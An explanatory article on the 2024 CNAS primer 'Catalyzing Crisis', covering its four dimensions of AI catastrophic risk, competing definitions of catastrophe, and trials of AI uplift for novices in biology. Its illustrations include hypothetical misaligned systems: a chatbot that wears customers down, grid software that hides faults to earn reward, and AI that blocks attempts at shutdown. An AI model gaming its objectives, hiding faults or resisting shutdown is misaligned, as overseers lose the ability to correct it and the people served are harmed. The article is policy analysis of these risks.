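# The CNAS primer "Catalyzing Crisis" (2024) and its four sources of AI catastrophe

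## What the primer is and the vocabulary it uses

*Catalyzing Crisis* is a 42-page primer by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers on how artificial intelligence could cause a national-security catastrophe. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published it on June 11, 2024. The primer mostly sorts issues that other researchers had already studied into four categories, which Drexel and Withers call dimensions of AI safety. The 22 issues range from pilots who trust the autopilot too much to models that nobody can switch off.

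Kurt Campbell and Michèle Flournoy founded CNAS in 2007. It is a bipartisan nonprofit of modest size, with a staff of 45 to 50 and an operating budget of $13.6 million for fiscal year 2023, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its influence comes largely from its people, many of whom have held posts at the Pentagon, the State Department, the White House or the CIA. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so the primer's claims belong to Drexel and Withers alone.

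Drexel works on competition between the United States and China. Before CNAS he worked at the UN's migration agency and the American Enterprise Institute, earned a master's degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and did investigative research in Xinjiang. This background is relevant because the primer's most contentious claim concerns China. Withers had been a policy analyst in several New Zealand government departments and holds a master's degree in security studies from Georgetown. Neither man came from machine-learning research, and the primer doesn't claim that either did.

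The primer is for national security practitioners and policymakers. Five weeks after publication, CNAS held an online panel, *AI Catastrophic Risks and National Security* (2024), where Drexel and Paul Scharre, the center's director of studies, joined officials from the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security and a staff director from the House Committee on Homeland Security. The Homeland Security Digital Library's *AI and Catastrophic Risks for National Security* is a short summary of the primer for similar readers.

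### The project and its funding

The primer came out of a CNAS project called AI Safety and Stability. When CNAS (2022) announced the project on August 17, 2022, three months before ChatGPT, it was mainly concerned that armed forces would adopt software that might fail. Scharre described AI as "powerful but brittle". The project's first line of work was anticipating, preventing and mitigating catastrophic AI failures. The others were better assurance at the Defense Department and governance of compute, the specialized chips that AI systems need.

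Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, funded the primer. CNAS credited it in the 2022 project announcement, and Drexel and Withers thank it in their acknowledgments for making the primer possible. A grant record at the foundation Good Ventures, *Center for a New American Security* (2022), lists $5,149,398 over three years, awarded in July 2022 for work on AI policy and governance, and notes that the amount changed in April 2024. The date and purpose fit the project that CNAS announced the following month. The grant averages about $1.7 million a year, roughly an eighth of the center's 2023 budget. Good Ventures also lists a follow-on grant of $8,324,325 over three years.

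Open Philanthropy made the 2022 grant under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, so the money came from people who already thought the subject important. The grant more likely affected the choice of topic than the primer's conclusions, since CNAS might have produced far less on AI catastrophes without it. CNAS accepts donations on the written condition that it keeps full control of the content, and the primer doesn't read as if it were written to please a funder worried about advanced AI. Drexel and Withers describe debates about existential risk as "cantankerous" and warn practitioners against fixating on worst cases.

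Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving (2025) in November 2025 and still funds the project, now called *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability*. The project's list of risks has also changed. In 2022 CNAS wrote of AI systems failing, while the current list includes "future misalignment or loss of control from agentic AI systems". Agentic systems are ones that carry out long tasks on their own.

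### The debate that the primer joined

The primer appeared a little over eighteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had 100 million users within two months, according to a figure Drexel and Withers cite. They also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023 in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. Developers began to write rules for themselves. In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a commitment to tighten safeguards as its models grew more capable. The policy covered large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

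OpenAI followed in October with a new Preparedness team. The announcement, *Frontier risk and preparedness*, named four areas for the team to track:

- persuasion tailored to the individual
- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning a model that can copy itself and keep itself running

OpenAI published a 27-page framework for scoring such risks that December. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, the head of the team, told Axios in *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). Between the two OpenAI announcements, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain and agreed that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm.

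Drexel and Withers complain that, for all this activity, catastrophic risks with a bearing on national security were getting lost. On one side they saw a debate about harms already under way, such as bias and discrimination, and on the other a quarrel about human extinction. Between the two lay events such as an AI-assisted biological attack, a financial meltdown or an unintended nuclear exchange, which would be terrible but which a state could in principle survive and manage. (They draw the line between catastrophic and existential risk by how far an event outruns a state's ability to respond.)

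The primer's complaint about a lack of attention is only half convincing on its own evidence, because two leading laboratories and 28 governments had just used the word "catastrophic" in formal documents. The complaint holds up better for newspapers and the security bureaucracy, where the word could mean almost anything and people often used it interchangeably with "existential".

### Misuse, accident and misalignment

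Three words recur in nearly all writing on AI risk, and people use them loosely enough that it helps to fix them now.

Misuse occurs when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm. For example, a scammer copies a young man's voice from a video clip, then phones his grandmother, pretending to be him, and begs for bail money. The voice software works correctly, and the harm comes from how the scammer uses it.

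An accident is unintended harm caused by a fault in a system or by the way people use it. Accidents with AI often involve both. For example, a navigation app with an old map might direct a driver toward a bridge that no longer exists, and the driver might not notice after having stopped reading road signs.

Misalignment means a system competently pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. For example, a company might train a customer-service chatbot by rewarding it for every complaint it closes, and the chatbot might become very good at wearing people down until they give up. Nothing has malfunctioned, but no one at the company wanted customers treated this way.

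A rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart is to imagine a more capable system in the same place. A better navigation app would know about the bridge, while a more capable chatbot with the same reward would get rid of even more customers. Many people would call the chatbot's failure an accident too, because nobody meant any harm.

AI developers had already drawn part of this distinction in 2023. Anthropic traced catastrophic risk to two sources: people who deliberately misuse a model, and models that act on their own against their designers' intent. OpenAI, in a statement for the British summit, treated misuse and the alignment of superintelligent systems as separate problems, and set up its Preparedness team to handle misuse. The division wasn't strict, since that team also had to watch for models replicating themselves, which might not require a malicious human. Neither company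 gave ordinary accidents a separate heading, whereas CNAS had started from accidents in 2022, with a focus on brittle military software. The primer therefore combined the concerns of two groups, one worried about what a very capable model might do or help someone do, and the other about unreliable machines in dangerous places.

### The four dimensions and their 22 issues

Drexel and Withers divided the subject by where a danger arises, rather than using misuse, accident and misalignment as their headings. They posed a question for each dimension.

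| Dimension | Question, in brief | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| New capabilities | Which new abilities does AI bring to various fields, and what harm could come of them? | Dangerous capabilities; latent capabilities; emergent capabilities |
| Technical safety challenges | How can faults in the technology itself make risks worse? | Alignment, specification gaming; loss of control; calibration; robustness; explainability and interpretability; adversarial attacks |
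| Integrating AI into complex systems | What can go wrong in a high-risk system once people build AI into it? | Automation bias; operator trust; the lumberjack effect; deskilling, enfeeblement; eroded sensitivity to operations; emergent behavior; tight coupling; release and proliferation |
| Conditions of AI development | How does the setting in which developers work affect the safety of what they build? | Corporate and geopolitical competitive pressures; systemic underinvestment in technical safety R&D; deficient safety cultures; engineering memory life cycles; social resilience |

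Among the terms for new capabilities, a dangerous capability is one that could do great damage, such as helping to design a pathogen. An emergent capability is one that appears as models grow and that nobody predicted from smaller models. A latent capability is one that a model already has but nobody has yet found or drawn out.

The technical dimension starts with alignment, the task of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Specification gaming is an alignment failure in which a system meets the literal terms of its objective but defeats the purpose, as the chatbot did. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop a system. Robustness is the ability to keep working in unfamiliar conditions, and calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. Adversarial attacks are inputs designed to make a system go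 wrong. Explainability and interpretability concern whether people can work out why a system produced a given result.

Most of the vocabulary in the third dimension is older than modern AI and comes from the study of cockpits, control rooms and power stations. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over other evidence, and operator trust is the broader question of whether people rely on a machine as much as its reliability warrants. The lumberjack effect, named after falling trees, is that the more work a machine does in normal operation, the worse people cope when it fails. Staff can also lose awareness of what is happening in the system they run (eroded sensitivity to operations), or lose the skills to run it unaided (deskilling or, across a whole society, enfeeblement). Tight coupling means that parts are linked so directly that a failure spreads before anyone can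 intervene. Release and proliferation is the spread of models beyond their developers.

The last dimension covers companies and countries racing each other, organizations neglecting safety, and too little funding for safety research. It also includes social resilience, which is a society's capacity to take a shock and recover, and "engineering memory life cycles," which appears to refer to how a profession learns from a disaster and then forgets the lesson a generation or so later.

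A few of the 22 issues could be sorted differently, though the problems are minor. Social resilience has more to do with the people affected by a catastrophe than with how anyone develops AI, and release and proliferation would fit at least as well beside competitive pressures, since releasing a model is a developer's decision. Thirteen of the issues fall under the last two dimensions, which cover the operators, organizations, markets and governments around a model. A list from an AI laboratory in 2023 would have looked quite different. OpenAI's four areas, for example, were all things that a model might be able to do.

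"Emergent capabilities" and "emergent behavior" are easy to confuse, but they are separate issues. The primer lists the first under new capabilities and the second under integration into complex systems. An emergent capability belongs to a single model, such as one that can do arithmetic when its smaller predecessors could not. Emergent behavior belongs to a whole system and arises from the interaction of its parts. In motorway traffic, for example, a jam can form without a crash or roadworks because each driver brakes a little harder than the one in front, and inspecting each car would not reveal the cause. Similarly, a developer who tests one model thoroughly before release has some chance of catching an emergent capability but very little chance of catching emergent behavior, which doesn't exist until the model is at work among other systems and people.

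### Factors instead of forecasts

Drexel and Withers decline to predict which AI catastrophes are most likely. They give several reasons, chiefly that the risks will depend on how people build AI into domains where a failure could disrupt society, a process that had barely begun in June 2024. They thought that deep-learning systems did not yet significantly change the existing catastrophic risk in any single domain, at least not obviously. They therefore build the primer around factors that shape the risk rather than around scenarios, though they mention possible catastrophes and cite past incidents in finance, cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and nuclear command as hints of what could come. They distill these factors from earlier research in a range of fields, and explain how each works and why it bears on catastrophe.

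The approach suits a technology that changes this fast. A scenario written in 2024 about a particular model and a particular weapon could look dated within a year, whereas automation bias will probably last as long as people operate machines. The approach also suits readers who must watch many domains. A financial regulator and a nuclear planner have little use for each other's scenarios, but both can ask whether their operators would notice a wrong answer.

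The drawback is that the table gives no probabilities or ranking, so a reader who could fund only three safeguards couldn't tell from it which three to choose. Drexel and Withers add that the issues are most likely to lead to catastrophe in combination. This is plausible, but it makes choosing harder, since 22 issues form 231 possible pairs, even without counting larger combinations. A list of factors is also hard to prove wrong. Almost any AI disaster would fit somewhere under the four dimensions, so a good fit after the fact is weak evidence for the scheme. A harder test is whether the dimensions draw attention to something a reader would otherwise have missed, or leave out something that later turns out to matter. Drexel and Withers break their own rule against forecasting once, when they say that a catastrophe would probably begin in China.

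## How the primer defines a catastrophe

Drexel and Withers measure a crisis by the response it requires from a state, without setting a threshold for deaths or financial losses. The CNAS primer places crises on a four-step spectrum, and a hypothetical AI incident helps show what each step means.

An emergency calls for a local response. Suppose a city's ambulance service uses software to assign crews to calls, and an update makes it confuse streets with similar names. Three people die overnight before the dispatchers notice the error and go back to radios and a wall map.

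A disaster requires a regional response. Suppose an AI system that balances a power grid misjudges a heat wave and wrongly shuts down power lines. Parts of two American states lose power for four days, and 200 people die, most of them elderly. The governors open cooling centers, call out the National Guard and borrow generators from neighboring states.

"Catalyzing Crisis" defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest levels of state response, is at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and causes large-scale losses of life or economic vitality. Suppose a small group uses an AI model to help make a contagious virus and releases it in several airports. Hospitals fill up before anyone realizes that the outbreaks have a common source, the national government closes the borders a week too late, and 300,000 people die. This would be a catastrophe even though the country still has a government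 and recovers.

An existential event overwhelms every state's ability to respond and ends in the irreversible collapse of civilization or in human extinction. For example, AI systems that run most of the world's factories, ports and power stations might pursue a goal nobody chose and block every attempt to shut them down. Food distribution would fail on every continent, and no unaffected country would be left to send help.

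### The case for putting catastrophic risks first

Drexel and Withers want national security officials to attend to catastrophic risks before existential ones. They argue that catastrophic risks are less speculative and that the capabilities behind them are closer to development. Many are also variants of dangers that the US government already treats as priorities. CNAS's commentary *To Avoid AI Catastrophes, We Must Think Smaller* (2023), published nine months earlier, made a similar complaint that regulators were focusing on long-term dangers while nobody had put checks on tools like MegaSyn. Researchers had used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery system, to design thousands of novel chemical weapons within hours.

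The claim that these risks are less speculative has held up well. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, describes models that found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. These incidents were hypothetical not long ago, though they fall short of catastrophe. The primer's intended readers also seem worried. In a survey used for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. The result deserves some caution because the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks, supported the survey.

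A "less speculative" risk can still be hard to estimate. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with five other threats to civilization. It estimated that a supervolcano erupts about once in 15,000 years. But it found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of an AI-enabled catastrophe, and called the likelihood "deeply uncertain".

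The argument from nearness has held up less well. In November 2026, Ziosi and colleagues were telling California to prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and may set off a very rapid rise in capabilities. If that happens, a model that could threaten everybody might come soon after one that could help cause a catastrophe. An official who planned to deal with catastrophic risks now and existential ones later could then have little time to prepare for the existential ones.

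The overlap with existing dangers is probably the most useful argument for a government, because agencies can extend plans they already have. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover AI-enabled shocks. An opinion article in The Progressive, *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), argues that proposed American AI policies provide for ongoing oversight but contain no protocols for a crisis. Still, a pandemic plan is a reasonable start on a plan for an AI-assisted pandemic, since hospitals treat patients in much the same way whether or not AI helped design the virus.

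This argument doesn't extend to a model that has escaped its developer's control, because no older plan exists for that. Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond to and recover from six threats, including AI. They listed measures such as stockpiles and evacuations for the other five, but for AI they wrote that the heading was not applicable because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain. The overlap therefore favors work on misuse and accidents over work on loss of control, regardless of which dangers are greater.

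Drexel and Withers also leave the stakes out of this comparison. People who put existential risks first usually argue that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so even a small chance of it could outweigh a more likely catastrophe. The primer's case rests on likelihood and timing, so it doesn't answer this argument. It works better as advice on who should do what, since a defense department has a duty to protect one country over the coming years and can do that without settling how much future generations matter. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes, however, that the two framings sometimes lead to different recommendations.

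### A definition that depends on the responder

Because the scale depends on a state's capacity, the same event can rank differently in two countries. The blackout that killed 200 people ranked as a disaster in the United States. A similar blackout on an island with one power station and two hospitals might require the whole government and substantial foreign help, which would make it a catastrophe. A city-state like Singapore has almost no regional level of response.

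American officials are used to this way of thinking. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which led to the RAND study, uses a similar test, quoted by Willis and colleagues. A catastrophic incident may be one that quickly exceeds the resources of state and local authorities, or that interrupts government operations badly enough to threaten national security.

Measuring capacity has an advantage with AI, because AI can both make a crisis bigger and make a state worse at handling it. Drexel and Withers give the example of AI tools that degrade public information. In the virus case, a flood of convincing fake medical advice might keep sick people at home or send healthy ones to crowded clinics. A capacity-based definition would include that damage as soon as it weakened the response, while a definition based on deaths would include it only after more people had died.

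The drawback is that a single scale has to measure both how many people an event affects and how severe it is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose taxonomy Willis and colleagues summarize, rated risks on each separately. His examples were the thinning of the ozone layer, which affects everybody but is endurable, and a genocide, which destroys only one people. Drexel and Withers's scale has no obvious place for an event that permanently destroys one country but no others. Such an event is worse than a catastrophe from which a state recovers, but it doesn't overwhelm every state.

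The definition of "existential", the top of the scale, is also contestable. The 2022 act limits the term to human extinction, while Bostrom includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. The primer's definition falls in between, covering extinction and irreversible collapse. A worldwide dictatorship that used AI surveillance to stay in power forever would be existential under Bostrom's definition but not under the act's. It is unclear whether the primer's definition would cover it, because such a state would have plenty of capacity and could exist without any collapse.

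The word "mismanaged" causes a different problem, because it makes an event's ranking depend on the government's response as well as on the AI system. If two governments faced the same AI-assisted virus, one might spot it within days, isolate the patients and lose 400 people, while the other suppressed the first reports and lost 300,000. The two events would rank differently although the AI system did the same thing in both. This makes sense for an emergency planner, who can't change the virus but can improve the response. It is much less helpful for anyone judging a model before release, who would have to guess how well some future government will perform. If mismanagement is part of what makes an event a catastrophe, a government with a record of mismanaging crises will also have more catastrophes almost by definition, which bears on the primer's claim about China.

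### Size without cause

An event's place on the scale also doesn't depend on its cause. Misalignment, for instance, can produce crises at every step. A hospital system rewarded for short waiting lists might learn to delay registering patients, and a few could die. Maintenance software for a power grid might learn to hide faults because it is rewarded for reporting fewer of them, and a region could lose power. *Off Target* (2026), a CNAS working paper on alignment and national security, gives a larger military example, in which an imperfect logistics algorithm wastes some effort but a misaligned one is more likely to create catastrophic vulnerabilities because it keeps optimizing for the wrong thing. The invented existential event above was also a case of misalignment.

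Ordinary software errors can also cause grave harm, even when nothing is wrong with the system's goal. In 1991, a timing error in a Patriot missile battery let an Iraqi Scud through, and 28 American soldiers died in Dhahran.

The cause of an incident matters because greater capability can make a misaligned system worse, as with the complaint-closing chatbot. If weak software causes a local emergency, an upgrade may well solve the problem, but upgrading a misaligned system that caused an emergency of the same size may turn the next one into a disaster. An official who sorted incidents by size alone would give both the same priority and would probably misjudge one of them. Drexel and Withers discuss causes elsewhere, under their four dimensions, but the scale itself does not include this warning.

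### Definitions with numbers

A fixed threshold is easier to apply in advance. California's Senate Bill 53, or SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has one of the lowest. The text is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

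- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

A frontier model here means a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

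The figure of 50 was 100 earlier in drafting, according to a California State Assembly analysis that gives the same $1 billion. New York also lowered its threshold, but by amending its act, from 100 or more people to more than 50, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The number looks more like a legislative choice than the result of a calculation.

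Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, use a threshold close to California's. They define an AI catastrophe as an event at least as bad as a major natural disaster, which they take to mean dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They note that this also fits the most severe tier of China's disaster-relief plan.

Willis and colleagues use a very different scale, with a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, which they take from a paper submitted to the UN's disaster-reduction office. They add their own measures, such as harm to government stability and quality of life. They don't think the numbers are enough by themselves. Cancer, for example, kills about 10 million people a year, but few people would call each year of it a new global catastrophe.

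| Definition | People | Money | Limits on cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexel and Withers | No number; needs the highest level of state response | No number | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Three kinds of conduct by a frontier model |
| Zhang and colleagues | At least dozens of casualties | Billions of dollars | None beyond AI |
| Anthropic's policy of 2023 | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A model must directly cause the harm |
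| UN paper that Willis and colleagues use | More than 10 million deaths | More than $10 trillion | None |

The UN paper's threshold is 200,000 times California's when measured in people and 10,000 times when measured in money. Two officials could therefore agree that AI might cause a "catastrophe" while one means something on the scale of a bad motorway pileup and the other means something on the scale of a world war. An incident just over California's threshold would usually be an emergency or a disaster on the primer's scale. The low threshold suits a law that decides what developers must assess and disclose. Willis and colleagues were comparing threats to civilization, so they needed a much higher one.

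SB 53's limits on cause may matter more than its numerical thresholds. Of the primer's examples of AI catastrophes, the law clearly covers a biological attack carried out with a frontier model's help. It probably doesn't cover a financial meltdown from AI trading, since bad trading isn't on its list of conduct. It also wouldn't cover most accidental exchanges of weapons, because it excludes lawful federal government activity, which would include most American command systems. MegaSyn wouldn't be covered because it wasn't a general-purpose model. Nor would the invented blackout, though it killed 200 people, four times California's threshold. The law thus leaves out most of what can go wrong when people build AI into complex systems, which is the longest list in the primer.

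There is also a dispute over who should set these limits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that the military push for AI lets technologists decide how much risk is tolerable, and argues that governments and legislatures should decide instead. SB 53 partly addresses this concern. Legislators set the number of casualties, but large developers still write their own thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

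### Harm that builds up

SB 53 requires a single incident, and Drexel and Withers also write about events. Some critics think this misses how an existential catastrophe might come about. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a decisive path, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one. On the accumulative path, smaller harms from AI gradually weaken economies and political institutions. No single harm would end civilization, but together they weaken it until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

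Researchers who study other disasters think in similar terms. The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023), a briefing on disaster risk, screened a list of 302 hazards for those that could escalate into global or existential catastrophes when they meet matching vulnerabilities. Willis and colleagues explicitly count slow harm as catastrophic, including harm from the continued integration of AI into critical infrastructure. They also treat the collapse of civilization as both a possible result of a catastrophe and a possible route to extinction. On this view, "catastrophic" and "existential" can be two stages of one process, so it makes less sense to tell officials to deal with one before the other.

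Drexel and Withers could reasonably reply to Kasirzadeh that if smaller shocks wear down a society until it can't survive the next one, then preventing catastrophes and recovering well from them, as the primer advises, also reduces existential risk. The primer's dimensions also include enfeeblement and social resilience, which are slow processes, though its scale of crises doesn't account for them. Kasirzadeh makes the related point that the accumulative view can reconcile seemingly incompatible perspectives on AI risk.

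The reply is weaker against an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They observe that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. That need shrinks as AI takes over those roles. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, as when a company cuts its costs or a ministry clears its backlog, and a firm that keeps its human workers may lose out to one that doesn't. The changes can also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to lobby for weaker worker protections. People could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system rebelling or any single incident that looks like a crisis.

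Preventing catastrophes would do little to stop this process, because it might not involve any. For years it could look like economic growth. The primer's scale fits it particularly poorly because the scale assumes a state that notices a threat to its people and tries to respond, and here the state would be losing its reasons to do so.

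## Dangers from new capabilities

The primer's first dimension, new capabilities, covers dangerous things that AI systems can do or help people do. Its three issues differ mainly in how people discover these capabilities. People may seek out a dangerous capability on purpose, as MegaSyn's users did when they set the software to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Developers discover emergent capabilities unexpectedly when they train a larger model. Latent capabilities go unnoticed until somebody finds a way to draw them out.

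One ability can raise all three issues. A new model might be good at breaking into networks even though its predecessor was very bad at it, and people might not notice until a customer connects the model to the right tools. Developers mostly guard against dangerous abilities by testing for them before release, so they can miss an ability that appears without warning or that their tests fail to reveal.

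### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, popularized the idea of emergence. In one of its examples, language models over a wide range of sizes got almost every three-digit sum wrong, but past a certain size they began to get many right. If the ability to help build a weapon emerged the same way, a developer could test one model, find it useless for that purpose, and train a dangerous one a few months later.

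Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how tests are scored. Tests often give credit only when the whole answer is right. If an answer takes ten steps and a model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right | The same, with one retry at each step |
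|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 99.9% |

The model improves gradually at the steps, but its score on whole answers jumps from 11 to 90 percent. A model that gets half the steps right would get about one whole answer in a thousand right, which on a hundred-question test usually looks the same as having no ability. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family of models with partial credit for nearly correct ones, and the sudden jump became a fairly smooth rise. They also made image-recognition models seem to acquire abilities suddenly, just by choosing a harsher scoring method.

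This undercuts the more mysterious reading of emergence, in which a model changes in kind at some critical size. It also suggests scoring the steps of a task as well as the result. But sudden danger remains possible, because real tasks, like those tests, often give no credit for partial success. Burglars who get through nine of ten locked doors steal nothing, and police who counted only thefts would see very few until the burglars were already good at every door. Partial credit also helps testers forecast a jump, rather than explain it afterward, only if somebody has worked out beforehand which task to worry about and what its steps are.

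The table's last column assumes that the model or its user notices each failed step and can retry it once. A model that gets 80 percent of steps right then finishes the job 66 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent when every mistake is final. Help with diagnosing failures can therefore matter as much as help with the original plan, which is relevant to the biology discussed below.

### Abilities that nobody has drawn out

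A model's score also depends on how people use it. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues raised one GPT-3 model's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from about 18 percent to 79 percent by adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to each problem. They did not change the model, and anyone with access to it could have typed that sentence earlier.

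Better tools can have a similar effect. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, the instructions and software around a model that let it act. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model reached a 25 percent success rate using about 13 percent as much text processing as it needed with an unoptimized one.

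A test before release therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and AISI acknowledges that such tests may generally underestimate a model's full capabilities. Developers know when to look for emergent capabilities, since those come with a new model. But latent capabilities can turn up at any time, and a developer can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download.

### What Drexel and Withers expected in biology

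Two months after the primer, Drexel and Withers applied their four dimensions to biosecurity in CNAS's *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024). They didn't treat AI as the main source of biological danger. The Soviet Union ran a huge bioweapons program without it, and well-meaning scientists have accidents in a growing number of high-risk laboratories. Terrorists have had limited success with biological attacks because such weapons are hard to make and use. New methods of editing and synthesizing genes are also changing these risks regardless of AI.

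They judged AI's own effect on biological risk so far to be "marginal". Their most pressing concern was that general-purpose models might soon help terrorists obtain dangerous agents, especially by working out why an experiment had failed. They considered weapons aimed at particular genetic groups speculative. Predicting exactly how and when the risks would develop was "a fool's errand", they wrote, so they named four things to monitor:

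- how well general-purpose models can give instructions for advanced experiments
- how far automated laboratories, and "cloud labs" that run experiments for remote customers, reduce the need for skill
- research into why some people's genes make them more susceptible to a disease
- research that makes it possible to engineer viruses more precisely

"Marginal" was a fair reading of the evidence at the time. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, some with the internet alone and others with a language model as well. The RAND researchers found no significant difference in the plans' viability, but 15 teams are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

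Others expected this to change soon. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in July 2023 that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, and researchers have since published much better evidence, nearly all of it about the first item on Drexel and Withers's list.

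### Trials with novices

The largest trial in a physical laboratory ran from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks for five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading AI models of the time, with safety filters switched off. Nobody showed the participants how to use the equipment, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

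AI made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 percent succeeding against 55 percent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

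So few people finished that the main comparison is weak. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but a moderate effect remains quite possible.

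Many people took the result to mean that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the hands-on know-how that is hard to get from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalyzed the trial and found another cause. One task began with choosing the right pieces of DNA from a bank of 17, which is done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials had asked for the correct ones, but many had asked for several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 took both the right pieces and a workable method into the laboratory. Of those, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41 percent at the hands-on stage, about twice the 21 percent implied by the original count.

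The 29 may have been the more careful participants, so 41 percent is probably too high for the whole group. Even so, the models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A trial with current models could well find a larger effect. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Their evidence is their own laboratory experience, which is weaker than evidence from a trial.

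AI already made a big difference in 2025 on tasks that people can do entirely at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted. The study was fairly small, with ten people doing all the written and multiple-choice problems and 47 doing the programming ones. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so the novices were not making full use of the models' abilities.

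AISI found a similar gap in planning. In its 2025 report, the odds that a novice would write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high with AI as with the internet alone. (Because these are odds, the success rate rose by less than 4.7 times. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, for instance, about 54 percent of the AI group would have.) AISI also reported that the best models beat human experts by almost 90 percent at troubleshooting laboratory work, the ability that Drexel and Withers had singled out. In its internal studies, novices who used a model more were also more likely to succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but Hong and colleagues found no such link. AISI hadn't published the details of its studies, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

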